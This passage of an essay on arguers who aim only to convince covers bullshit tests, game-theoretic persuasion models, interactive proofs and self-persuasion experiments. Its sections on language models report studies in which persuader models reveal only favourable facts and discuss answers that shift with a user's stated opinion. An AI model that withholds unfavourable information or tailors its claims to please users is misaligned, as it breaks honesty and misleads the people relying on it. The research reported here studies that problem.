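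An observer could find out which only by changing the facts while keeping the reception the same. Ames would need to believe that the sister is abroad and that nobody else will read the lease. The scientist would need a result that he thinks no one can replicate. This is hard to arrange, because the arguer has to believe that nobody is checking while the observer checks.

Some liars also pass this test. Stokke and Fallis describe children who send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun. If the library were somewhere else, they would change their directions so that he still missed it. Their answers depend on the facts as closely as an honest person's would. The observer therefore has to check whether the answers change with the facts and whether they change towards the truth.

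Conversely, a careful and honest arguer can fail this test. If the landlord had kept the rent clause in a private side letter, Burke would have given the same advice whether or not the clause existed. It is fairer to ask whether he would have answered differently if the evidence available to him had been different.

Stokke and Fallis suggest that truth doesn't guide a speaker if she would make the same statement for the same reasons whether or not she believed it. Louise wants to sell an umbrella to a man who is going to Chicago, so she tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, which she believes is false. If she had believed it, she would still have said it to sell the umbrella. Jerry would rather watch television than go to a friend's house, so he says he is having dinner with his mother. If that had been true, he would have said it because it was true. By this test, Louise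 is both lying and bullshitting, while Jerry is only lying.

The contrast is plausible but fragile. Stokke and Fallis raise the worry that Louise, if she believed in the rain, might also mention it because it was true and merely be pleased about the sale. Louise and Jerry would each use the same words either way, so they differ only in their reasons, which the listener can't see. Burke, who is careless, also passes the test, because he would have said that the shop would fail if he had believed it. Varying his beliefs tests only his sincerity. To test his accuracy as well, one can vary the evidence.

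An observer can also keep the facts the same and change the audience. If Ames reads identical accounts for two clients and recommends expansion to the one who wants it and caution to the one who doesn't, he isn't basing his advice on the accounts. This test is often easier to arrange than a change in the facts, but honest advice can also differ between clients. A client's opinion can itself be evidence, particularly if she has run bakeries for thirty years, and an honest adviser will be more cautious with a client who can't afford to lose the money.

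### When an argument feels clear

Even a conscientious arguer has to decide when he has investigated enough. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that we often decide this by feel, and that other people can exploit the feeling.

Nguyen argues that because nobody can look into everything, we need a signal for when to stop, and the feeling of clarity serves as one. It is usually a reasonable signal because real understanding does make thinking easier. Someone who understands a bakery's finances can easily sort its costs, see how they are connected, and explain a bad month to someone else. But a set of ideas can give people that sense of ease without the understanding. A manipulator even has an advantage in producing it, because he needn't make his ideas fit the facts. People who adopt those ideas feel that they have understood, and stop looking before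 they find the flaws. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, which have an explanation for anything, and simple scores such as step counts and citation rates, which are much easier to grasp than health or wisdom.

Suppose a franchise company sends Burke a chart that sorts small shops into "ready to grow" and "not ready" by their profit margins. The company tried several charts and kept the one that advisers liked best. When Burke reads it, it seems to explain everything about the baker's shop, and he tells her to expand. But the chart has no row for the lease. Burke believes what he says and has no wish to flatter her, yet he has passed on a claim that the company chose because advisers liked it. An observer who questioned him about his motives would find nothing wrong with them.

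A sincere arguer who relies on the feeling of understanding is in effect his own audience, and what convinces him may have the same faults as what convinces the baker. He would do better with a check that doesn't depend on how an idea feels, such as a prediction that could fail or a colleague whose job is to object. But he can't check everything this way, and Nguyen himself insists in a later essay that limited beings must take shortcuts and trust one another. Clarity alone isn't a reason for suspicion either, since true explanations often feel clear too. Nguyen identifies a way for honest people to go wrong, but it would take experiments to find out how often they do.

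### Whether language models can bullshit

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) applies Frankfurt's idea to language models. People often call a model's false statements lies or "hallucinations". The paper argues that both words imply some concern with the truth, whereas the models are designed to give the impression of describing the world accurately rather than to do so.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. In a recorded explanation, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries defines the soft kind as anything produced without regard for the truth. The hard kind also involves trying to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, as Frankfurt's orator does. The case for calling a model's output soft bullshit is stronger than the case for calling it hard bullshit, because the soft kind doesn't require the model to have intentions.

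Indifference to the truth may be too weak a requirement for bullshit, though. A pocket calculator has no regard for the truth, yet nobody calls its sums bullshit. A good reply is that its makers designed it to get sums right, but this moves the argument from what a machine cares about to what its makers built it to do.

Published responses disagree about this. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit*, a post on a Springer Nature site for researchers, objects to applying Frankfurt's concept to a system that isn't an agent. This objection counts against hard bullshit much more than soft. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that a model can bullshit, in the sense of answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But she argues that a model with suitable guardrails needn't do so, and that the tendency therefore varies between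 models, much as it does between human speakers. One merit of her view is that developers could do something about the problem, though much depends on what counts as assessing an answer.

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy*, Routledge (2025) thinks that earlier replies, including Fisher's, either miss the original argument or answer only part of it. He argues that the charge of bullshit has implausible implications, and that philosophical theories of what artefacts are for describe language models better. He also presents evidence that the word harms education by conflicting with current good teaching practice and hiding possible benefits of the technology. Even if he is right about education, the harm is a reason to choose another word and doesn't bear on whether the description is true.

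Looking at function does help. But developers now train models against automatic checks as well as human ratings, so the claim that nobody designs these systems to get things right is too sweeping. Even so, a model that is accurate wherever a check exists might be like Ames with the sister in the room.

The counterfactual test is easier to apply to a model than to Ames, because an experimenter can run the same model many times. She can change a fact in a document while keeping the user's message the same, or change only the opinion the user expresses. She can also compare the model's statements with some measure of what it internally treats as true, as a proposed "Bullshit Index" does. She can do all of this without deciding whether the model has attitudes. If the model's answer changes with the user's opinion while the document stays the same, and that opinion is not evidence about the matter,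 then something other than the evidence is determining the answer.

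## Formal models of arguers who want only to convince

The tests in the previous section are attempts to infer an arguer's aim from what he says. A modeller can instead assume that the arguer cares only about acceptance and work out what he will say to a given audience.

Suppose the baker accepts sound arguments 80% of the time and polished but unsound ones 90% of the time. If Ames has one of each in favour of the second shop, he will use the unsound one, because it is more likely to earn him the fee. If the baker then starts checking arguments with an accountant, and this cuts her acceptance of unsound ones to 60%, Ames will switch to the sound argument. He cares no more about the truth than before, but he now gives the same argument Burke would give in his place.

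The check doesn't have to be very good to have this effect, since Ames switches as soon as unsound arguments work slightly less often than sound ones. But he needs a sound argument to switch to, and if the shop is a bad idea, there may be no sound argument for opening it. He then carries on giving bad advice, because an unsound argument still works 60% of the time and silence earns him nothing.

To stop Ames, the baker has to penalize him when she catches him, which happens in the 40% of cases where she rejects his unsound argument. If his fee is 1 and the penalty is *c*, he gains 0.6 − 0.4*c* on average. This is negative when *c* is more than 1.5, so the penalty has to be more than one and a half times his fee.

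A penalty can also be too high. The baker wrongly rejects 20% of sound arguments, and if she penalizes those too, an honest adviser gains 0.8 − 0.2*c*, which is negative when *c* is above 4. Penalties between 1.5 and 4 fees deter bad arguments and leave good ones worth making. Without the accountant, no such range exists, because unsound arguments would pay until *c* reached 9 and a rising penalty would deter the honest adviser first.

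These percentages are invented, and the example treats the baker's acceptance rates as fixed. A real client may know how Ames earns his living and take that into account. Economists allow for this by looking for an *equilibrium*, in which the arguer and the audience each do the best they can given how the other behaves. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this theory into two traditions, one in which the arguer can withhold information but can't lie, and another in which he can say anything.

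### When silence is bad news

Suppose a man is selling a used oven and has an engineer's certificate that grades it from 1 to 5. He can hide the certificate but can't forge one. The buyer thinks each grade is equally likely and will pay more for a better oven.

If every seller hid his certificate, the buyer would expect a grade of 3 on average, so a seller with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show his. Once those sellers do, an oven without a certificate must be a 1, 2 or 3. The buyer then expects a 2, so the seller with a 3 shows his certificate too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so the seller with a 2 also shows his. In the end, the buyer correctly takes a missing certificate to mean a 1.

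Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version of this result, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about his product and earns more commission the more the buyer buys. He can be as vague as he likes, but he can't say anything false. The proof is short:

1. The salesman could always show the buyer everything. So whatever he says instead must leave her with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full data would.
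2. A buyer who understands his strategy is right on average. If her estimate is too high in some cases, it must be too low in others.
3. By the first step it is never too low, so it is never too high either. He hides nothing that matters to her decision.

An arguer who aims only to convince tells the buyer as much as a truth-seeker would. He has to, because she assumes that anything he withholds is as unfavourable as it could be, an attitude Milgrom calls extreme scepticism.

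The result depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has something to withhold. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets her verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test of the product sometimes gives no clear result. Suppose that half of all ovens are good, that the inspection is inconclusive for one oven in five, and that a seller can't prove that his inspection was inconclusive. Out of 100 sellers, 40 show that their oven is good. The other 60 keep quiet, 40 because they know their oven is bad and 20 because they know nothing. Ten of those 60 ovens are good, so the buyer gives a silent seller's oven a one in six chance of being good. This estimate helps the sellers who know their oven is bad and hurts the sellers who know nothing, half of whose ovens are good.

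Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes the facts he left out are no better than the worst one he reported, but she still knows less than he does. Ames might similarly fill his half-hour with the baker by talking about the busy street and the healthy accounts, and never get to the lease.

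Language models show part of this pattern. *Verification Required* (2026) has models play both the persuader and the audience. In its disclosure game, fabrication largely disappeared, but the persuaders instead revealed only the favourable attributes. One model relied on omission so heavily that its audiences became pessimistic and sceptical, which made it less persuasive. The most persuasive models also tended to be poor at judging what other models told them.

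### When talk is cheap

Now suppose Ames has no certificate to show and the baker can't check anything he says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse this situation, which economists call *cheap talk*. In their model, an informed sender gives a message to a receiver whose interests only partly agree with the sender's, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both.

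Suppose the baker will spend between nothing and £100,000 on the second shop, and every amount in that range is equally likely to be the best for her. Ames knows the best amount but wants her to spend £12,000 more. If she believed any figure he gave, he would add £12,000 to the best amount. If she learned to subtract £12,000, he would add £24,000. As long as she acts on exact figures, he has a reason to inflate them, so in equilibrium she can't learn the exact amount from him.

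He can still tell her something vague. Suppose he says only whether the best amount is above or below £26,000. If he says "below", she spends £13,000, the middle of the lower range, and if he says "above", she spends £63,000. With only these two messages to choose from, Ames prefers the true one. When the best amount is £20,000, he would like her to spend £32,000. She would spend £19,000 less than that if he said "below" and £31,000 more if he said "above", so he says "below". When the best amount is £30,000, he wants her to spend £42,000, and £63,000 is closer to that than £13,000, so he says "above". The boundary has to be £26,000 because at that amount he wants her to spend £38,000, which is halfway between £13,000 and £63,000, so he doesn't mind which he says.

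*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the algebra for this version of the model, in which each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and the one it wanted. Let the range have length 1 and let *b* be the sender's bias, here 0.12. For the sender to be indifferent between the two messages at each boundary, each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the shortest has length *ℓ*, their lengths add up to *Nℓ* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *ℓ* must be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if *N*(*N* − 1) is less than 1/(2*b*).

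The more their interests differ, therefore, the less information Ames can give her. With a bias of £1,000, he can divide the range into at most seven intervals. The maximum falls to four at £4,000, three at £8,000 and two at £12,000. From £25,000 upwards there is only one interval, so his advice gives her no information.

Ames too would be better off if he could commit to reporting the exact amount and have the baker believe him. She would then always spend that amount, and he would miss his own target by £12,000 every time. With two vague messages, he still misses by £12,000 on average, but the miss varies from case to case, which makes his expected loss about three and a half times as large.

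The model has other equilibria, including one in which Ames talks at random and the baker ignores him. Crawford and Sobel's result that the receiver does better as interests converge assumes that the two sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but gave a correct proof of the theorem. A more practical limit is that the baker has to know how biased Ames is. If she takes his figures at face value, he adds £12,000 and gets what he wants.

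When the equilibrium holds, everything Ames says is true. He says "above £26,000" only when the best amount is above £26,000. An observer who checked his statements would find them accurate but vague, and Burke would be just as vague if he were unsure of the amount.

### Choosing what to find out

In both of these models, Ames already had his evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies an arguer who decides what evidence to look for. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and will convict if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Before any investigation, both put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, for example by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. He must then by law report the full result.

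Suppose 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 if the investigation were perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in every seven innocent ones, which makes 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she therefore thinks guilt is exactly 50% likely, and she convicts because the model resolves ties in the prosecutor's favor. She convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor, who has said nothing false, designed the investigation to get convictions. She also knows how it works.

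The judge gains nothing from the evidence. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times. With the prosecutor's investigation, she rightly convicts 30 people and rightly acquits 40, so she is again right 70 times.

Evidence can't move a rational judge's beliefs in one direction only, because the average of her beliefs after the investigation has to equal her belief before it. Here her estimate of the chance of guilt rises from 30% to 50% for 60 defendants and falls to zero for the other 40, so the average is still 30%. The falls don't hurt the prosecutor, because she would have acquitted those 40 anyway, and they make the rises possible. The largest share of defendants he can get convicted is the starting probability divided by the threshold, or 0.3/0.5 = 60%. A demanding standard of proof protects the innocent even when the prosecutor controls the evidence. If the judge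 insisted on 90% certainty, he could get at most about 33 of the 100 convicted, about three of them innocent.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't distort or hide a result once he has it. Kamenica (2019) notes that this assumption gives the arguer more power to commit himself than other models of communication do. But he adds that the outcomes are the same if the arguer publicly chooses how much he will privately learn, and then decides which of his verifiable findings to reveal. In that version, a sceptical judge can get the prosecutor to reveal whatever he found by treating silence as bad news, as Milgrom's buyer does, but she can't make him investigate further.

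Ames could exploit this by paying for a careful count of Saturday shoppers and giving the baker the full report. Anyone who checked it would find it accurate. Burke would instead have paid a solicitor to read the lease. They differ in what they chose to investigate, and an observer who studies only their arguments may never think to ask about that.

Knowing an arguer's aim doesn't necessarily protect the audience. The judge knows what the prosecutor wants, yet half the people she convicts are innocent. In the cheap-talk model, closer alignment between the two sides' preferences helps the audience, but Kamenica and Gentzkow find that it can reduce how much the arguer communicates.

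### Choosing how to read the evidence

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study the case where everybody has the same facts and the arguer can only suggest how to interpret them. A "model" in their paper is an account of how the data came about, and the audience adopts whichever model makes the data most likely.

In their first example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. If all five really had the same chance of success, and the investor initially thought every possible chance equally likely, she should put the next start-up's chance at 57%. A persuader who wants her to invest tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three start-ups count. By that reasoning, the chance is 80%.

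The investor compares how well the two accounts fit the exact sequence of two failures and three successes. The sequence had a probability of 1.7% if the chance of success stayed the same throughout, and 8.3% on the persuader's account. The persuader's account is false, but she adopts it because it fits about five times better.

The persuader's account fits so well partly because the persuader chose the turning point after seeing where the failures stopped. A more careful investor might allow for this by averaging over the four points where the change could have come. That lowers the fit to 3.8%, which is still more than twice that of the true account. To resist the persuader, she would also need to believe beforehand that entrepreneurs seldom change so abruptly. The investor in the model has no prior beliefs about which accounts are plausible.

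She does have beliefs about how common success is, which limit what a persuader can do. In another of their examples, Pat thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and he will invest in a fund if he thinks it at least 50% likely to be good. The fund he is considering had high returns last year. He believes that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time, so he had put the probability of high returns at 35%, and he now thinks the fund is 43% likely to be good.

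A broker could tell Pat that only good funds ever have high returns, and that they always do. If Pat believed this, he would be certain that the fund was good. But high returns would then have had only a 20% chance, which fits what happened worse than his own view does, so he rejects the claim. The broker does better by saying that good funds always have high returns and that bad ones have them just under 19% of the time. This fits exactly as well as Pat's own view and raises his estimate that the fund is good to 57%, so he invests. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that, in general, the better an account fits what people already know, the less it can change their minds.

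Even so, audiences often accept the wrong account, including when they have heard the right one. This happens most easily when the data really are random, as in financial markets, because the true account then explains them poorly and a persuader can find a pattern in the noise. More data may not help, because a longer record gives the persuader more places to say that everything changed.

An audience can end up worse off for having listened to this persuader, whereas the prosecutor's judge was right at least as often as if the prosecutor had never spoken. But the investor is less sophisticated than the judge. She can't think of accounts for herself, and she doesn't allow for the persuader's motives or for his freedom to choose an account after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold, in weaker form, when the audience is more suspicious of biased persuaders.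 People who can invent rival explanations, or who remember how many funds have been called "different this time", should be harder to mislead.

### Arguers on opposite sides

A natural remedy is to hear from somebody who wants the opposite. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines how far this works when the parties can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, because her scepticism will make even a single party disclose. If she is naive or badly informed, competition isn't generally enough to bring out everything relevant, though it helps much more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

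Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known. Suppose the baker's current landlord would lose her as a tenant if she moved her business to the new premises, and he has a copy of the new lease. He will show her the rent clause, and she can read it without having to be suspicious of anyone. But if the second adviser is the letting agent, he gains from the new lease just as Ames does, and she may listen to both without hearing about the rent. A second adviser also doesn't help if neither adviser has the lease.

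Competition over interpretations works less well than competition over evidence. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, a persuader who offers an honest account that fits the data loosely can lose to a rival whose account fits better. Each side therefore moves towards accounts that fit the data too well. Such accounts make the data unsurprising, so the audience hardly changes its mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that a persuader who wants the audience to believe the truth may do better with a false account that leads to the right conclusion, because a rival will find it harder to beat. If Burke were competing with Ames before an investor who judged accounts by their fit, he might have to use the same sort of argument as Ames.

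This makes it hard to predict what a judge will learn from two opposed arguers. Researchers have since tested this with people and language models.

### Proofs that a dishonest prover can't fake

In all these models the audience weighs what it hears. For some mathematical claims, computer scientists have found procedures that make this unnecessary. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in the 1980s. In these, a *prover* with unlimited computing power wants only to convince a *verifier* who has little, and will say anything to do so. The verifier asks questions, some of them chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim.

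A good procedure has two properties, *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that a prover who follows the rules can get the verifier to accept a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, whatever strategy he uses, can get her to accept a false claim except with a small probability. Soundness here describes the whole procedure, not a single argument.

The standard example, due to Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. An arguer can easily convince someone that two graphs are isomorphic by showing her the renaming. Convincing her that they aren't is harder, because she would need to know that every possible renaming fails, and even graphs of 20 points have more than two quintillion.

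Suppose the prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. They proceed as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. She renames the points of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new renaming each time, and she rejects the claim if he ever gets one wrong.

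If the claim is true, her scrambled graph is isomorphic to only one of the two originals. The prover has the computing power to find out which, so he is always right. If the claim is false, A and B are the same graph with the vertices named differently, and any scrambled graph is as likely to have come from A as from B. The scrambled graph then contains no information about the coin, so the prover can only guess, and he is right half the time. His chance of always guessing right halves with each round, and after 20 rounds it is 1 in 1,048,576.

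In the example at the start, checking reduced the acceptance of unsound arguments to 60%, so the penalty for getting caught had to exceed one and a half times Ames's fee to deter him. If he could get a false claim accepted only once in a million attempts, a penalty of about a millionth of his fee would be enough.

The verifier tests the prover's claim by asking questions to which she already knows the answers, and which he can answer reliably only if the claim is true. She doesn't have to judge how good his reasoning seems or ask what he wants. Unlike Plato's orator, who could win over an ignorant crowd without knowing medicine, the prover has to be right to win over an equally ignorant verifier. She still doesn't learn why he is telling the truth, because a vain prover and an honest one would give the same answers.

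Adi Shamir showed that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an unreasonable amount of time. But the claim has to be precise enough for the verifier to ask questions that nobody could answer reliably if it were false. A supplier who tells the baker that his expensive flour tastes different could prove it by tasting loaves and identifying which flour she had secretly used in each. That wouldn't show her that customers would pay more for the bread, and no one has a comparable test for whether she should open a second shop.

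### Language models in the cheap-talk game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues used the cheap-talk model to test language models. They gave each language model a number between 0 and 1, the true state, and asked it to send one short message to a receiver, who would then choose a number. The receiver wanted to match the state, while the language model's payoff was highest if the receiver's number exceeded the state by a bias of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. One version of the prompt stated only the payoffs, another told the language model to maximise its own payoff, and a third told it that accurate and honest communication was important.

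The planned experiment used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, with 200 different states for each combination of bias and prompt. The researchers later added four models that reason at length before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. With some further conditions, the total came to 39,569 requests. The researchers left Llama out of the pooled results because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.

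The receiver was a statistical procedure that learned from the recorded messages which states tended to go with each message. To measure how much a model revealed, the researchers divided the range into twentieths and calculated what share of the uncertainty about the state the messages removed. A share of 1 means the messages identify the right twentieth every time, and 0 means they reveal nothing about it.

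| Bias | Most intervals possible in theory | Share revealed in theory | Share the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as it allows. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. The models revealed almost the same amount whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty.

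The models sent precise messages, typically the true state plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they sent were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who has seen enough of these messages can subtract the bias and recover the state, so exaggerating gave the models no advantage.

Lack of ability explains only part of this. In another condition, the researchers told each model how many intervals the equilibrium had. The reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. The reasoning models may not have worked the intervals out, since the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. When the researchers gave an impossible number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash still named a correct one in 9% to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, compared with at least 65% when the number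 was right.

The first analysis rated GPT-5.5 as barely informative, although it was stating the equilibrium intervals almost perfectly, because the program that decoded the messages read "Interval 7" as the number 7. The researchers found the mistake by scoring the text of the messages directly, and they recommend this kind of check for any similar benchmark.

The high scores don't show that the models preferred honesty to profit. In 29 of 32 comparisons, telling a model the number of intervals lowered its payoff. The equilibrium strategy is the best one against a receiver who is also playing the equilibrium, but this receiver had adapted to whatever the model sent. Against such a receiver, a revealing message gives the sender a higher payoff than a vague one. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness gave them the higher payoff.

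The scores also measure how informative the messages are, not whether they are truthful. If the state is 0.40 and the bias is 0.12, a model that sends "0.52" scores well because a practised receiver can work back to 0.40. A receiver who took the number at face value would choose 0.52, as the sender wants, and the same message would have succeeded as persuasion. Because most of the messages were bare numbers, it is hard to say whether the models were misreporting the state or naming the choice they wanted the receiver to make.

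None of the eight models had trained on this game. In earlier simulations by Condorelli and Furlan, artificial agents learned to communicate by playing the game repeatedly, and their messages also tended to become less informative as the bias grew. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train language models as persuaders in related games, rewarding them based on what the receiver does.

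## Experiments on people who are rewarded for convincing others

In the models above, Ames's fee affects what he tells the baker but not what he thinks of the shop. But a real person who spends all afternoon looking for reasons to open a shop may come to think that it should open.

To settle this, an experimenter has to assign the sides at random. Comparing the beliefs of real persuaders isn't enough, because people who already like a project are more likely to take a job promoting it.

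### Debaters who argue a side they didn't choose

University debating tournaments announce a motion, randomly assign teams to argue for or against it, and give them 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four tournaments, covering 19 motions. The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after the preparation time, and after the hour-long debate but before the judges announced the result.

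In one debate, the motion was to regret the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. To measure *factual belief*, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area did their country more harm than good, which would support the motion if true. To measure *confidence*, they asked how likely the side arguing for the motion was to win most of the debates on it in other rooms, so that debaters' views of their own skill wouldn't affect the answer. Accurate answers to both questions raised a debater's chance of winning a cash prize. To measure *attitude*, they had debaters divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, such as a campaign for free movement.

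The two sides had the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. The table shows the gap between their beliefs once they knew which side they were on. A positive number means that each side leaned towards its own case.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Attitude (nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

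Before the debate, the gaps in factual belief and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. The attitude gap was statistically significant only after the debate. In an earlier version that covered only two tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues also reported a shift in attitudes. The later online tournaments didn't show one before the debate, perhaps because debaters rushed the donation question, which came last and was the most complicated.

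These effects are modest. The 7-point gap is between the two sides, and the tournament judges, who had no side, gave answers about midway between them. A debater told to attack free movement had therefore shifted against it by only 3 or 4 points, and one told to defend it had shifted about as far the other way. On average, the effects were about a fifth of the size of those in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference: journals may prefer striking results, and laboratory researchers may pick topics on which people are easy to sway.

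Hearing the other side didn't undo the shift. The debaters had listened, since they could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side after the debate, up from 2.8 before. But none of the three gaps changed by a statistically significant amount. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual belief, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. The next day, that gap was 80% of its size just after the debate.

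Differences between left-wing and right-wing debaters did shrink. Before the debate, the factual beliefs of debaters whose politics matched the motion were 4.6 points more favourable to it, and afterwards the gap was only 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this is because many debaters had drawn a side that went against their own politics and spent the hour defending it. Debaters' beliefs seem to have stayed biased only where they had a side to defend.

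In the online tournaments, the researchers randomly varied the prize for accurate answers between €5 and €50, and the larger prize made no detectable difference to factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but this could have been chance. If the debaters had merely been loyal to their side when they filled in the survey, more money should have reduced their bias. The bias also cost them money, since they had about a 65% chance of winning the prize, compared with 69% for the judges.

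Among debaters with more than the median years of experience, the gap in factual belief was 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest. Experience didn't reduce the gap in confidence. The judges, who were also experienced debaters, predicted the confidence gap almost exactly and overestimated the factual gap by about a third, so the bias evidently persisted even though debaters knew about it.

### Lawyers and litigants

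The effect can be larger when people predict whether their own side of a case will win. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 students at two leading American law schools stage a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. He randomly assigned each student to be counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant, or a justice. Afterwards, more than half of the government's counsel predicted that the government would win, but fewer than a fifth of the defendant's counsel did. The share of justices who predicted this was in between.

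The bias is detectable without knowing how the Court would have ruled. As Spamann points out, if two randomly chosen groups give systematically different odds for the same event, at least one of them must be wrong. Most of these students had held their roles for 40 minutes or less. In two of the semesters, he reminded half the students that they should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

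The best-known experiments on this subject concern bargaining. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Each pair had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they failed, they had to accept the award of a real judge who had read the same papers. Before bargaining, each person guessed the judge's award and said what a neutral person would think fair.

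Some people learned whether they were the motorcyclist or the driver before they read the case papers, and others only afterwards. The idea, as Autor explains in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they have already made. Learning the role first drove the two sides' estimates further apart. Schwardmann and colleagues report an effect of 1.09 standard deviations for the fair settlement and 0.93 for the judge's award.

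Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. The effects on people's estimates fell to 0.65 and 0.39. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect on settlement. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication a success, which seems fair for the bias in people's estimates but generous for the effect on settlement.

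Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a modified version of a related 2015 experiment on self-serving belief with a larger sample and didn't reproduce its main results. If anything, beliefs moved in the opposite direction. The experiment wasn't about persuasion, so it doesn't bear directly on the debaters or the law students, but the failure to reproduce its results is a reason to distrust the larger effects in this literature until someone replicates them.

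*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked each side which other districts were a fair comparison for setting pay. The answers were self-serving and were associated with bargaining failures. But the negotiators were not randomly assigned to sides, and Autor notes that they may have answered strategically.

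### Looking for reasons on one side

The obvious explanation is that people look for arguments for their own side and then forget how selectively they looked. During their 15 minutes, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explained 14% of the shift in factual belief, 44% of the shift in confidence and 58% of the shift in attitude. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* proposes a similar mechanism. If an auditor has argued that a client should keep her firm because she can help the client succeed, those reasons will come to mind when she has to judge whether the client can stay in business.

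The debaters couldn't look anything up, but most persuaders can, and they choose where to look. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel found in a 2017 laboratory study, according to Schwardmann and colleagues, that people who were going to persuade others searched for evidence in a biased way. If Ames finishes the accounts and feels that he has read enough, he can be biased in this way without deliberately avoiding the lease.

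This explanation suggests a remedy, which *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested on the motorcycle case with 49 pairs of business students. Before bargaining, the researchers told half the pairs that disputants often overlook weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list the weaknesses in theirs. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the others, and 96% of these pairs settled, compared with 65% of the others. Only ten pairs in the whole experiment failed to settle, so the difference in settlement rates rests on few cases.

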